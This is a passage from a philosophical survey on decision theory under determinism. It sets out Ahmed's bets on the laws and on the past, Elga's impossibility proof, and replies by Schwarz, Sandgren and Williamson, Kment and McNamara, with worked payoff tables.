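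*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) describes EDT and the main versions of causal decision theory (CDT) as different ways of supposing that an agent takes an option. To suppose in EDT that her hand goes down, Ana treats this as something she has just learned and updates her other beliefs. In counterfactual versions of CDT, she asks what would be true if her hand went down.

In EDT, Ana's evidence about voting therefore supplies the weights that the ignorance view lacked. She may use her knowledge of causes to set these probabilities, but causes don't appear in the formula.

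### Roads that were separate all along

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed argues that we should think of decisions as "choices between roads that were separate all along", and that the common picture of a fork in a road, with one past behind the agent and several futures ahead, is misleading. In Ana's case, the past was always going to lead to her hand staying up on one road and going down on the other. She doesn't know which road she is on until she chooses.

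The pasts that go with each road usually differ only in microscopic details that nobody cares about, so Ana can ignore the differences. Ahmed calls this "the openness of the past". He needs only the claim that each choice would be evidence of a different past, whereas Dorr needs the claim that the past would have been different if Ana had acted differently.

Ana asks which road would be better news and acts on the answer. Her asking and acting are among the events that make up the road. Like the machine that compares payoffs, she doesn't try to predict her road and then follow it.

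### The bet on the laws

Ahmed uses two bets to argue that CDT does not work equally well for determinists. If it did, his picture would be optional. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) reconstructs the first bet, which Ahmed published in 2013.

Suppose Vera is a physicist who is 99 per cent confident that Newton's laws are true without exception, and suppose that these laws are deterministic. She must either endorse or deny the laws in a paper. She cares only about being right, which is worth 1, while being wrong is worth 0. It seems obvious that she should endorse them.

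Lewis's account of counterfactuals gives a different result. Suppose first that the laws are true and Vera endorses them:

1. The past and Newton's laws together entail that she endorses the laws.
2. If she had denied them, the past would have been the same until moments before, when a small miracle would have occurred.
3. Newton's laws would then have been false, because the same past and the same laws would have led her to endorse them.
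4. So by denying the laws she would have denied a falsehood, and she would still have been right.

Suppose the laws are true and Vera denies them, so she is wrong. If she had endorsed them, a miracle would have made them false, so she would still have been wrong. If the laws are false, they would almost always have been false whatever she did, so she would be right to deny them and wrong to endorse them.

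The table adds probabilities to these cases, assuming that Vera's choice is no evidence about whether the laws are true and that she is 90 per cent confident she will endorse them.

| Actual situation | Probability | Result of endorsing | Result of denying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws true, Vera endorses them | 0.891 | Right | Right, after a miracle |
| Laws true, Vera denies them | 0.099 | Wrong, after a miracle | Wrong |
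| Laws false, Vera endorses them | 0.009 | Wrong | Right |
| Laws false, Vera denies them | 0.001 | Wrong | Right |

Endorsing the laws has a causal value of 0.891, and denying them has a causal value of 0.891 + 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.901, so under CDT Vera should deny them. The difference of 0.01 is her probability that the laws are false. If she were certain of the laws, the two options would have equal value.

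In some unusual cases, the laws are false but would have been true if Vera had endorsed them. For example, the only exception to them might occur in her brain as she decides to deny them. These cases give endorsing no advantage over denying, because Vera actually denies the laws in them and is right, since the laws are false. Williamson and Sandgren show that whenever Vera would be right if she endorsed the laws, she would also be right if she denied them.

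EDT gives the expected answer. The laws are 99 per cent likely to be true whichever option she takes, so endorsing is worth 0.99 and denying 0.01.

In *Decision-making under determinism*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines how someone who followed the causal advice would have to explain the choice to a colleague. In Vera's case, she would say that she does believe in Newton's laws, but since she is denying them, they would have been false if she had endorsed them, so she had no way of saying something true. She could add that her colleague, who endorsed the laws, should be grateful to her, because he would have been wrong if she had joined him. Schwarz calls this defence bizarre.

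Anyone who rejects Ahmed's verdict must say either that Vera's situation is impossible or that she needn't back the claim she thinks much more likely. Elga finds little independent appeal in either option. Vera is sure that her choice does not causally influence Newton's laws, so it is strange for a causal theory to let those laws vary with her choice.

### The bet on the past

Ahmed's second argument appeared in a 2010 preprint, *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Billy has a proposition, P, written on a slip of paper in his pocket. He offers Suzie two bets on P. She takes the first by raising her hand and the second by lowering it.

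P is the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie will lower her hand. She knows what P is and is certain that determinism is true. The payoffs below are Sandgren and Williamson's. Ahmed's are the same except that the second bet wins only $1.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet (raise hand) | +$10 | −$1 |
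| Second bet (lower hand) | +$2 | −$10 |

On Lewis's account, the distant past would have been the same whichever bet Suzie took. Whether P is true in a given situation depends only on that past, because "the actual laws" always refers to the laws of our world. P is therefore outside her influence. If p is her probability for P, then:

U(first bet) = 10p − 1(1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(second bet) = 2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10

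The first bet is better by 9 − p dollars, which is at least $8. It dominates the second bet because it pays more whether P is true or false.

But if Suzie takes the first bet, she raises her hand, so the past did not determine that she would lower it. P is then false and she loses $1. If she takes the second bet, she lowers her hand, and determinism implies that the past determined her to do so, so P is true and she wins $2. She can work this out in advance, so EDT values the first bet at −1 and the second at 2, and recommends the second.

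Ahmed adds that a bookmaker could offer the bets repeatedly and take a dollar each time from anyone who followed CDT. The table's other two payoffs, +$10 and −$10, are possible only if a law of nature fails. Choosing the first bet is therefore like staking a dollar at 10 to 1 on such a failure, although Suzie is certain that none will occur.

Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist can't delete those two payoffs without changing CDT. Suzie doesn't know whether P is true, so she gives it some positive probability, and the causal formula uses the same probability for both bets. Winning $10 therefore gets positive weight, even though she is certain that it won't happen.

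Ahmed compares the mistake to a bad bet on tennis. Suppose an oracle tells you that Roger Federer will win 95 per cent of his future matches against Rafael Nadal, but that Nadal will win all those on clay. If the next match is on clay, you should ignore the first figure and back Nadal. Ahmed thinks CDT likewise judges Suzie's bets by how they pay out across a range of similar worlds, even though she has decisive information about how they pay out in the actual one.

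Giving up determinism doesn't remove the conflict. Ahmed describes a version with chancy laws and a proposition Q about the distant past. Suppose the laws make Q 20 per cent likely given that Suzie takes the first bet and 80 per cent likely given that she takes the second. The payoffs are now:

| | Q is true | Q is false | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$3 | −$1 | 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −$0.20 |
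| Second bet | +$1 | −$3 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = +$0.20 |

The first bet still dominates, so CDT recommends it, although Suzie should expect to lose money if she takes it. But all four payoffs are now consistent with the laws, and the case looks very much like Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time. Anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem will probably take the first bet too.

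### What the bet on the past really pays for

Schwarz discusses both of Ahmed's bets in another post, *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. He agrees that Vera should endorse Newton's laws, but he doubts that the bet on the past is a serious problem for CDT.

One of his objections is that Billy can't settle the bet by checking P, because nobody can inspect the state of the world 10 million years ago in enough detail. If Billy instead looks at Suzie's hand and infers whether P is true, he is really paying her $2 for lowering it and charging her $1 for raising it. She controls her hand, so lowering it is also the right choice under CDT.

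The wording of P causes a similar problem. In Ahmed's first, informal statement of the bet, P is the proposition that the past is such as to *cause* Suzie to take the second bet. P then seems to imply that she will take it. If so, she could make P false by taking the first bet, so P would be within her control and CDT would again agree with EDT.

Ahmed's precise version avoids the word "cause" but refers to "the actual laws", a phrase Schwarz considers ambiguous. Schwarz shows why with the sentence "everything is just as it actually is". Suppose a bet on this sentence pays $1 if it is true and costs $10 if it is false, while a bet against it costs $1 if it is true and pays $10 if it is false. The sentence seems trivially true, so anyone should bet on it.

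Suppose you bet that everything is as it actually is, which is trivially true. If you had bet against it instead, at least your bet would have been different from how it actually is, so you would have won $10. Betting against a trivial truth therefore seems to be the right choice under causal decision theory (CDT).

The sentence has changed its meaning. At first it was true in any world, because each world is just as it is. In the question about what would have happened, it described only our world, in every detail. Schwarz thinks the meaning of "the actual laws" shifts in the same way. On one reading, the phrase means whatever laws turn out to be true, and P means little more than that Suzie will lower her hand and not by chance. She can make P false by raising her hand. On the other reading, the phrase means the particular laws of our world, even when we consider situations in which those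 laws fail. P is then outside her control, but Schwarz thinks our confidence in the second bet comes from the first reading.

A clean version has to name the laws and leave out the bookmaker. Suppose Suzie is certain of Newton's laws. Let D be the claim that these laws and the state of the world 10,000 years ago entail that she will lower her hand. She wants D to be true as much as she would want $1,000,000, and she enjoys raising her hand as much as receiving $1,000:

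| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Lower her hand | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Raise her hand | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with D in place of the full box. Schwarz points out that D is in effect a prediction that Suzie will lower her hand. It would be good news if this prediction had been made, but she can't affect that now, while she can still enjoy raising her hand. He has no strong intuition about the case but leans towards raising the hand.

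Ahmed anticipated the comparison with Newcomb's problem. He reports that everyone he asked, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred the second bet, including causal decision theorists who take both boxes. But if Schwarz is right, they may have agreed because they imagined a bet that paid according to Suzie's hand. Ahmed also argues that only a very gullible person would believe in an infallible predictor, whereas many sensible people believe in determinism. This makes it more important that CDT's recommendations to determinists are good, but it doesn't show that Suzie would be wrong to raise her hand in the clean version.

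The bet on the past is therefore unlikely to persuade a committed two-boxer. The bet on the laws is more troubling for CDT because Schwarz's comparison doesn't carry over to it. Vera wants to say what is true about the laws, but according to CDT she should say what she thinks is false. She isn't giving up a small benefit to receive good news about something she can't affect. Boris Kment, who proposes a rival to both theories in *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, thinks Ahmed's examples support EDT and Newcomb cases support CDT.

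*Decision-making under determinism* also describes a problem case for EDT. Suppose Vera has strong evidence for both Newton's laws and D, where D now concerns her own hand. She must lower her hand to accept their conjunction or raise it to reject it, and she wants to be right. Her evidence suggests she should accept. But if she raises her hand, the conjunction is certainly false, because the laws and D together entail that she lowers it. Rejecting is thus guaranteed to be correct, while accepting carries a small risk of error. Under EDT, she should therefore reject a claim she has strong reason to believe.

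An evidentialist can accept this result. Rejecting the conjunction makes the rejection true, much as saying "I am speaking" makes that sentence true. Vera can therefore be sure she is right, however confident she had been that she would lower her hand. She can't defend denying only Newton's laws this way, because denying them is no evidence that they are false.

### Acts that are only bad news

A more familiar objection to EDT is that it tells people to avoid harmless acts that are merely signs of something bad. In one standard medical example, which Ahmed discusses, Susan believes that smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. (In reality, of course, it does.) She thinks the two go together only because a lesion tends to cause both. Suppose that smoking is worth 10 to her and cancer −1,000, and that she thinks 20 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of other people get cancer. If she goes by these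 figures alone:

V(smoke) = 10 − 0.20 × 1,000 = −190

V(don't smoke) = −0.02 × 1,000 = −20

EDT tells Susan not to smoke. But she believes that abstaining won't protect her, since she either has the lesion or doesn't. It seems she would be giving up a pleasure just to avoid bad news.

Evidentialists reply that Susan can learn about the lesion by introspection. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge to, she can notice the urge before she decides. Suppose 20 per cent of people with such an urge get cancer, whether or not they smoke. Once she takes her urge into account, smoking is worth −190 and abstaining −200, so EDT tells her to smoke. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence", because the urge is like a tickle that reveals the lesion.

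Ellery Eells extended the defence to cases without an obvious urge. He assumed that a hidden common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause. Eells called this self-knowledge a "metatickle". If his argument works in general, it also applies to Newcomb's problem, because whatever lets the predictor foresee her choice presumably works through her beliefs and desires too. EDT would then recommend taking both boxes.

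Brian Skyrms found a difficulty when he modelled the agent's deliberation as a process. In his model, she becomes more confident that she will take whichever option currently has the higher evidential value. The link between her choice and the contents of the box weakens only as she becomes certain of what she will do. If she begins undecided, one-boxing looks better, so she becomes more confident that she will one-box. As her confidence grows, the link weakens until the two options have equal value. She then stops, nearly but not fully certain that she will one-box.

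Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes the second part of this model. He assumes that the link keeps weakening for as long as the agent deliberates, because she keeps learning about her own inclinations. The table shows how the values change in a simple version, starting from his figures:

| | Chance of the million given one-boxing | Chance of the million given two-boxing | V(one-boxing) | V(two-boxing) |
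|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Later | 0.6 | 0.4 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| Tie | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| End | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first. In Skyrms's model, she gets stuck at the point where both options look equally good. Huttegger argues that she has no reason to stop there, since her choice is still correlated with the contents of the box and she may have more to learn. In his model, she continues to examine herself until that correlation disappears and two-boxing becomes better by $1,000. She ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

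The result depends on how well the agent can know herself. Lewis had objected that people who can't tell exactly how strong their desires are, or whose choices depend on something besides their beliefs and desires, also need a decision theory. Huttegger replies that we should compare the best versions of the two theories, and that an agent needs access to her beliefs and desires to use either.

He accepts, however, that the defence can fail when an agent doesn't act "with integrity", meaning that she doesn't expect her choice to depend only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. She might think the predictor knows something about her decision-making that she can't discover. Susan might suspect the lesion affects her choice without producing any urge she can notice. Smoking would then still be bad news, and EDT could still recommend abstaining. An evidentialist must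 either accept that Susan should abstain or explain why she should ignore evidence that an observer would use.

Ahmed is unlikely to take the second course. He argues in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018) that CDT goes wrong because it gives agents a special perspective on their own acts, from which they miss connections that observers can see. When the tickle defence succeeds, it doesn't require such a perspective, because an observer who knew about Susan's urge would also learn nothing more from seeing her smoke.

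Introspection can't make the two theories agree about the bet on the past. Even if Suzie knew her own beliefs and desires perfectly, it would still be certain, given determinism, that P is true if she takes the second bet and false if she takes the first. The connection follows from the laws and the content of P, so nothing she learns about herself can weaken it. A causal decision theorist who thinks Suzie should take the second bet must therefore change CDT or explain why it doesn't apply to her.

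## How causal decision theorists answer the bets

Causal decision theorists want to say that Vera should endorse Newton's laws, because she is 99 per cent confident of them and can't affect whether they are true. They also want to say that an agent in a Newcomb problem should take the extra prize, because nothing she does now can change the past. Elga proved that no theory in a large family can imply both conclusions.

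### An impossibility proof

The family includes EDT and the standard versions of CDT. These theories differ only in how an agent adjusts her probabilities when she supposes that she takes an option. Elga assumes that the adjusted numbers are probabilities, that they give probability 1 to her taking the option, and that the method of adjustment doesn't depend on what she cares about.

Suppose Vera endorses Newton's laws by raising her hand and denies them by keeping it down. Let L be the claim that these laws are deterministic and true without exception. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with Newton's laws, entails that she raises her hand. She might face either of two problems:

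- Betting on the laws: being right about L is worth 1 to her, and being wrong is worth 0.
- Newcomb on the past: the truth of H is worth M to her, and keeping her hand down is worth a smaller amount, T.

In Newcomb on the past, H corresponds to the full box and T to the extra $1,000. The table shows her probabilities after she supposes each option:

| | H and L | H, not L | L, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
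| Suppose she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Suppose she keeps it down | 0 | d | e | f |

If L is true and Vera raises her hand, the state of the world in 1900 must have entailed that she would, so H is true. If L is true and she keeps her hand down, H is false. This accounts for the two zeros. The contradiction then takes four steps:

1. In Betting on the laws, endorsing is right with probability a and denying is right with probability d + f. If she should endorse, d + f < a.
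2. In Newcomb on the past, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. If she should keep it down, M(a + b − d) < T.
3. Step 2 has to hold however small T is compared with M, so a + b − d cannot be positive. Therefore a ≤ d − b.
4. Steps 1 and 3 give d + f < d − b, so f + b < 0. But probabilities cannot be negative.

The conflict arises because Vera can't hold both H and L fixed. If supposing either option leaves the probability of L at 0.99, then a and e are both 0.99. If it also leaves the probability of H unchanged, then d equals a + b, so d is at least 0.99 too. The second row then adds up to at least 1.98, but it has to add up to 1. Elga shows that the same conflict arises for anyone who is more than 50 per cent confident of L.

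An agent who uses Lewis's small miracles holds the past (H) fixed and lets the laws (L) vary. One who uses Dorr's slightly different pasts holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary, so she endorses the laws but raises her hand in Newcomb on the past. Elga suggests that a follower of Dorr could accept this, since anyone who cares so much about the exact state of the world in 1900 has eccentric values.

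However, Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a bet that causes trouble for Dorr's account too. The bet is on the claim that the laws of nature, combined with the particular state the universe was in at noon yesterday, entail that Suzie keeps her hand down. Raising her hand wins $10 if the claim is true and loses $1 if it is false. Keeping it down wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. On Dorr's account, the laws would have been the same whatever she did, and the claim names yesterday's actual state, so its truth doesn't depend on her choice. Raising her hand is therefore $9 better either way. But Suzie is certain of determinism, so she knows she will lose $1 if she raises her hand and win $1 if she doesn't.

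Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, looks for a weakness in the proof. The proof combines an inequality from each of two problems, which assumes that Vera has the same probabilities in both. Fusco thinks that the prizes can change those probabilities. She models this on a story from Gibbard and Harper in which Death, who is almost never wrong, wrote in an appointment book weeks ago whether he would look for you in Damascus or Aleppo. As you become more inclined to go to Damascus, you become more confident that the book says "Damascus", although you can't affect what it says.

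Fusco treats the laws of nature as a predictor of the same kind. When the prize is for being right about L, Vera leans towards raising her hand and becomes more confident of H. When the prizes are from Newcomb on the past, she leans towards keeping her hand down and becomes less confident of H. So the letters in the table stand for different numbers in the two problems, and we can't combine steps 1 and 3.

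This is a good objection to the proof, but Ahmed's bet on the laws needs only one decision problem. If supposing either option leaves the probability of H unchanged, d equals a + b, so d + f is at least a. Denying the laws is therefore never worse than endorsing them, whatever probabilities Vera starts with. A causal decision theorist who rejects the shared probabilities still has to explain how Vera should suppose each option when she bets on the laws.

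### Impossible combinations

The zeros in the table illustrate a more general difficulty. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks it possible that the opaque box is full and that the past and the laws determine that she takes both boxes. In that situation, taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000, but taking one box is impossible, so it has no outcome to value.

She can't affect whether she is in this situation. By the reasoning that supports two-boxing, she should therefore give it the same weight when she evaluates one-boxing as when she evaluates two-boxing. But a sum that gives positive weight to a missing value has no total, so the causal formula can't rank her options. She has three ways to repair it:

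1. She can ignore the possibility that her choice is predetermined, even if her evidence suggests that it is.
2. She can ignore a situation only when she evaluates an option that the situation rules out. The weights then vary with the option, as they do in EDT, and two-boxing is no longer best in every version of the problem.
3. She can give the impossible combination a value anyway, for instance by asking what would have happened if she had taken one box. This exposes her to Ahmed's bets, because Suzie's prize of $10 belongs to just such a combination.

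### Treating the choice as open

An agent can be 99 per cent confident that the past settles her choice and still leave that possibility out of her calculation. This repair builds the assumption of an open future into decision theory without requiring the future to be open, so it is weaker than Pruss's conclusion that determinism is false.

Some causal decision theorists defend the assumption by denying that Suzie has a genuine decision to make. Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1988 that someone facing an infallible predictor can't consistently think both of her options are open. Sandgren and Williamson reply that the argument would apply to every choice by someone convinced of determinism, since the past and the laws are in effect an infallible predictor of everything she does. A compatibilist has no reason to accept that such a person never has a genuine decision to make.

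James Joyce, another leading defender of CDT, offered a more careful version in his 2016 review of Ahmed's book. He thinks whether someone faces a decision depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If Ana is wondering whether to take an umbrella, she can divide the possibilities into "rain" and "no rain". Neither entails what she will do, so she has a decision to make even if determinism is true. Suzie can't divide the possibilities this way because her winnings depend on what the past determines her to do. Once each possibility entails a single act, Joyce says, she is engaged in "an epistemic exercise, not an agential one".

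Joyce doesn't think that belief in determinism stops people from seeing themselves as free. McNamara reports in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that Joyce has stressed in conversation that the difficulty arises only in certain decision problems. But it is strange for Suzie to stop being a decision-maker because of what somebody has offered to pay her for. Sandgren and Williamson point out that compatibilists don't normally let anyone say, "I didn't really choose that; I only discovered what the universe had chosen." They see no reason to allow this excuse just because the agent cares about what the past determines.

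Ignoring predetermination can also be very expensive. Kment imagines an agent who must bet for or against determinism at these stakes:

| | Determinism is true | Determinism is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on determinism | +$1,000,000 | $0 |
| Bet against determinism | −$1,000,000 | +$1 |

Suppose she is 99 per cent confident of determinism, and taking either bet would not change her confidence. If she considers only the case in which her choice is open, she compares $0 with $1 and bets against determinism. She accepts a 99 per cent chance of losing a million dollars to gain a dollar in the remaining case. An assumption she makes only in order to decide shouldn't have this much influence on a bet about determinism itself.

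The "no decision" reply also gives no help when the past rules out some of an agent's options but not all of them. In an example from Sandgren and Williamson, an agent must take one of three bets, and she knows that exactly one of three situations obtains:

| | The past rules out bet 1 | The past rules out bet 2 | The past rules out bet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
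| Bet 3 | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Two bets remain possible in every situation, so even Sobel and Joyce should agree that the agent has a choice. Bet 1 is worthless because it wins $100 only in the situation where she can't take it. Yet causal decision theory recommends bet 1 if she is confident that she is in that situation. To see that she should take bet 2 or bet 3, she has to ignore the $100 she can't win while still considering the situation in which bet 1 would pay it.

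*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* considers a "no decision" reply to the bet on the laws. It proposes that an agent faces a genuine decision only if the facts about what each option would lead to don't depend on which option she takes. It argues that Vera's case fails this test on Lewis's account of counterfactuals, so decision theory doesn't apply to it, and people are mistaken when they regard it as an ordinary decision. This is hard to accept, because Vera is a physicist who has been asked whether a theory is true and has to answer yes or no.

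### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson developed their main proposal, Selective Causal Decision Theory, to handle bets on the past. They introduce it with the example of Simone, who is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. Someone offers her a bet on a claim about the past that she is 99 per cent confident is true. Accepting wins her a car worth $10,000 if the claim is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She knows that if the claim is true, the past and the laws determine that she will not accept.

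Simone can't win the car unless a law of nature fails. If she accepts the bet and the laws hold, the claim she bet on is false and she loses $10. However, "if I accepted, I would win a car" is probably true on Lewis's account, because that account allows a small miracle.

Sandgren and Williamson grant that this counterfactual may be true but deny that it gives her a reason to bet. Their theory has three steps:

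1. For each option, leave out every dependency hypothesis on which taking the option would certainly violate the actual laws.
2. Scale up the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses so that they add up to 1.
3. Apply the ordinary causal formula with these probabilities.

When Simone evaluates accepting, she leaves out the hypothesis that the claim is true. The hypothesis that it is false then has a probability of 1:

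| | Claim is true (99%) | Claim is false (1%) | Value under ordinary CDT | Value under Selective CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +$10,000 | −$10 | $9,899.90 | −$10 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A defender of CDT might reply that accepting the bet is evidence against the claim, so Simone's probability for it should fall as she becomes inclined to accept. That is true, but it falls only to about 0.1 per cent, at which point the two options have equal value. She should not be indifferent between keeping her $10 and making a bet that she can't lawfully win.

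The theory also gives the intuitive answer to Ahmed's bet on the past, which is that Suzie should take the second bet. She leaves out the two payoffs that would require a law to fail, so her first bet is worth −$1 and her second is worth $2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, all four outcomes are consistent with the laws and what the agent knows, so she leaves none out and takes both boxes.

Its advice is less clear when the agent isn't certain that an outcome is unlawful. Suppose Suzie is only 99 per cent confident that winning $10 would break a law. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether she should ignore that outcome only if she is certain that it is unlawful, if she is confident enough, or if she knows that it is. If she must be certain, then with even the slightest doubt about determinism she should take the first bet after all.

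They present the theory as a causal one that preserves the case for two-boxing. Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that the theory handles Ahmed's counterexamples well and lets determinists deliberate, but doubts that it can endorse two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem.

Newcomb's problem raises a worry for Selective CDT when the agent is certain that the past and the laws guarantee a correct prediction. Two-boxing with a full box would then violate the laws, and so would one-boxing with an empty box. If she leaves out both outcomes, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000. A defender of Selective CDT could accept this result and say that the case is more like Suzie's bet than the usual Newcomb problem. But then two-boxing is no longer a universal rule, because whether to take both boxes depends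 on what the agent believes about the laws.

Kment describes a bet that Selective CDT gets wrong even when the agent is certain of determinism. Yesterday somebody tossed a coin that had a 40 per cent chance of landing heads, and Suzie hasn't seen the result. Let P again be the claim that the past and the laws determine that she will lower her hand. Raising her hand wins her $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins her $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails.

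If Suzie raises her hand, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads. If she lowers it, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails. She therefore has a 40 per cent chance of winning if she raises her hand and 60 per cent if she lowers it.

Ordinary CDT gives a different answer. If p is her probability for P:

U(raise) = p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p

U(lower) = 0.6p

Raising her hand is better by 40 cents whatever p is. Selective CDT gives the same result because winning and losing are both lawful whichever way she moves her hand. She could raise it and win because of the coin, so she doesn't ignore the outcome "raise and win", even though part of its weight comes from P.

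### Assuming that the option is possible

Kment's own theory starts from everything that the agent's decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws and (unless there is backward causation) the whole past. To evaluate an option, the agent assumes that it is compatible with all these facts taken together, then asks how good the outcome is likely to be.

If B₁, B₂ and so on are complete descriptions of the facts that her decision doesn't affect, and ◇A means that option A is compatible with whichever of them is true, the rule is:

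U(A) = Σᵢ P(Bᵢ | ◇A) · u(A & Bᵢ)

In the bet with the coin, Suzie evaluates raising her hand by assuming that the past allows it, which means that P is false. She evaluates lowering it by assuming that P is true. The values are 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, as they should be.

Much like Pruss, Kment justifies the rule by arguing that an agent should try to agree with a better-informed version of herself who knows everything that her decision doesn't affect. Under determinism, this better-informed agent couldn't assign a value to one of the options, just as Pruss's Fred couldn't. But Kment has the agent estimate each option separately, using only the cases in which it has a value, so she never has to subtract one option's value from the other's within a single case.

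The rule gives the same values as EDT if the agent is certain that her choice is predetermined, and the same values as CDT if she is certain that it is open. If she is uncertain, the value of each option is a weighted average of its EDT and CDT values.

Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. She thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty and that, if her choice is predetermined, it is equally likely to be either one. The rule gives these values:

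| Probability that her choice is predetermined | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 10% | $525,789 | $475,211 |
| 100% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

With these prizes, one-boxing becomes better once she is slightly more than 0.2 per cent confident that her choice is predetermined. The causal part of the theory therefore makes little difference to anyone who takes determinism seriously. Committed two-boxers are unlikely to see the theory as fixing their view.

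They might also object to how suddenly the advice changes. Suppose the agent is certain that the past gives one of her options an objective chance of 99.99 per cent but leaves the other possible. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000. If she comes to believe that the chance is 100 per cent and that the past determines her choice, one-boxing becomes better by $979,000. Kment answers that the jump is unsurprising, because what she should believe on the assumption that an option is possible also changes suddenly. As long as both options are possible, she can infer nothing about the box from this assumption. Once only one is possible, she can infer what she will do and therefore what the predictor probably foresaw. Someone who finds the jump implausible could still take it as a reason not to evaluate options on that assumption.

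Kment's theory normally has Vera endorse Newton's laws, but not always. In one of his examples, a random device has decided which of three descriptions of the world is true:

| Description | Probability |
|---|---|
| The laws are true and determine that she denies them | 60% |
| The laws are true and determine that she endorses them | 10% |
| The laws are false and leave both options possible | 30% |

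Vera is 70 per cent confident that the laws are true. When she evaluates endorsing them, she leaves out the first description, because endorsing is impossible there. The other two have probabilities of 10 and 30 per cent, so endorsing has a 25 per cent chance of being right. When she evaluates denying them, she leaves out the second description. The other two have probabilities of 60 and 30 per cent, so denying has a one in three chance of being right. According to the rule, she should therefore deny the laws, even though she believes them.

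Kment finds this plausible on reflection. He argues that supposing an option should only eliminate the descriptions that exclude it, without changing the relative probabilities of the others, because Vera can't affect which of them is true. But this is the same kind of advice that made the original bet on the laws troubling for CDT.

### Letting context decide what to hold fixed

McNamara thinks that the causal formula is sound but that its users have applied it with too rigid an account of counterfactuals. What we hold fixed in a counterfactual depends on the conversation. We can truly say that Caesar would have used nuclear weapons if he had fought in the Korean War when we are thinking about the weapons of the 1950s, or that he would have used catapults when we are thinking about the weapons he knew.

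On this view, a decision problem raises a question about how the outcomes depend on the agent's options, and she should hold the answer fixed when she imagines choosing differently. Her choice must not causally affect which answer is true, and each possible answer must be compatible with all her options.

In the bet on the laws, Vera holds fixed whether the laws are true, so endorsing is worth 0.99 and denying is worth 0.01. In Newcomb's problem, holding fixed how much money the opaque box contains leads to two-boxing.

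The bet on the past raises two questions at once. Suzie could ask whether P is true, in which case her first bet is better whatever the answer. But she could also divide the possibilities by whether a law fails:

| | No law fails | A law fails just before she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| First bet (raise hand) | −$1 | +$10 |
| Second bet (lower hand) | +$2 | −$10 |

If she holds fixed that no law fails, the second bet is better. She can't hold both answers fixed, because together they entail what she will do. McNamara concludes that in this case she should hold neither fixed. There is then no single fact about what would have happened if she had taken the other bet, and she weights each possibility by how likely she thinks it is. The probability that she would win if she took a bet then equals the probability that she wins given that she takes it. Her calculation therefore matches EDT's, and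 she takes the second bet.

This also answers an objection from the philosopher Brian Hedden, whom McNamara quotes. Like Pruss, Hedden worries that a dependency hypothesis containing the whole past and the laws would leave all but one of the agent's options without a value. McNamara's hypotheses avoid this problem because they include only the facts that matter in the context.

McNamara escapes the impossibility proof by letting the method of supposing an option vary from one problem to another. Elga had suggested this approach but expected it to be hard to say which method applies, particularly in problems that combine the two bets. McNamara's treatment of Suzie's bet raises this difficulty for Newcomb on the past, where Vera could also describe the payoffs by asking about either H or the laws. If she should hold neither answer fixed, she should raise her hand, contrary to the causal advice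 that Elga was trying to preserve. If she should hold H fixed, McNamara needs to explain how her problem differs from Suzie's.

### Counting impossible outcomes

A causal decision theorist can also keep the original formula and accept its results. Sandgren and Williamson call people who think Simone should take her bet "die-hard causalists". They challenge these causalists to explain why she should do something that can benefit her only if a law of nature fails, when she is certain that none will.

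Hedden defends a position that could make some of these results easier to accept. In his counterfactual decision theory, an agent ranks options by what would probably happen if she took them, whether or not they would cause it. Kment gives an example in which this distinction matters. You and Mary each have a button, and the first press today will lead a government department to improve the world tomorrow. Mary is certain to press hers this evening. If you press yours this afternoon, you will cause the improvement, but it would have happened anyway. If you care only about the result, you have no reason to press.

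If counterfactuals rather than causes matter, Vera can no longer argue that she should endorse Newton's laws simply because she can't causally affect them. On Lewis's account, whether the laws are true depends counterfactually on what she does, even though her act doesn't cause a law to fail. Elga mentions this as one way to reject the claim that she must endorse them. This response gives Vera a principled reason to deny the laws, but her explanation to her colleague would sound just as bizarre.

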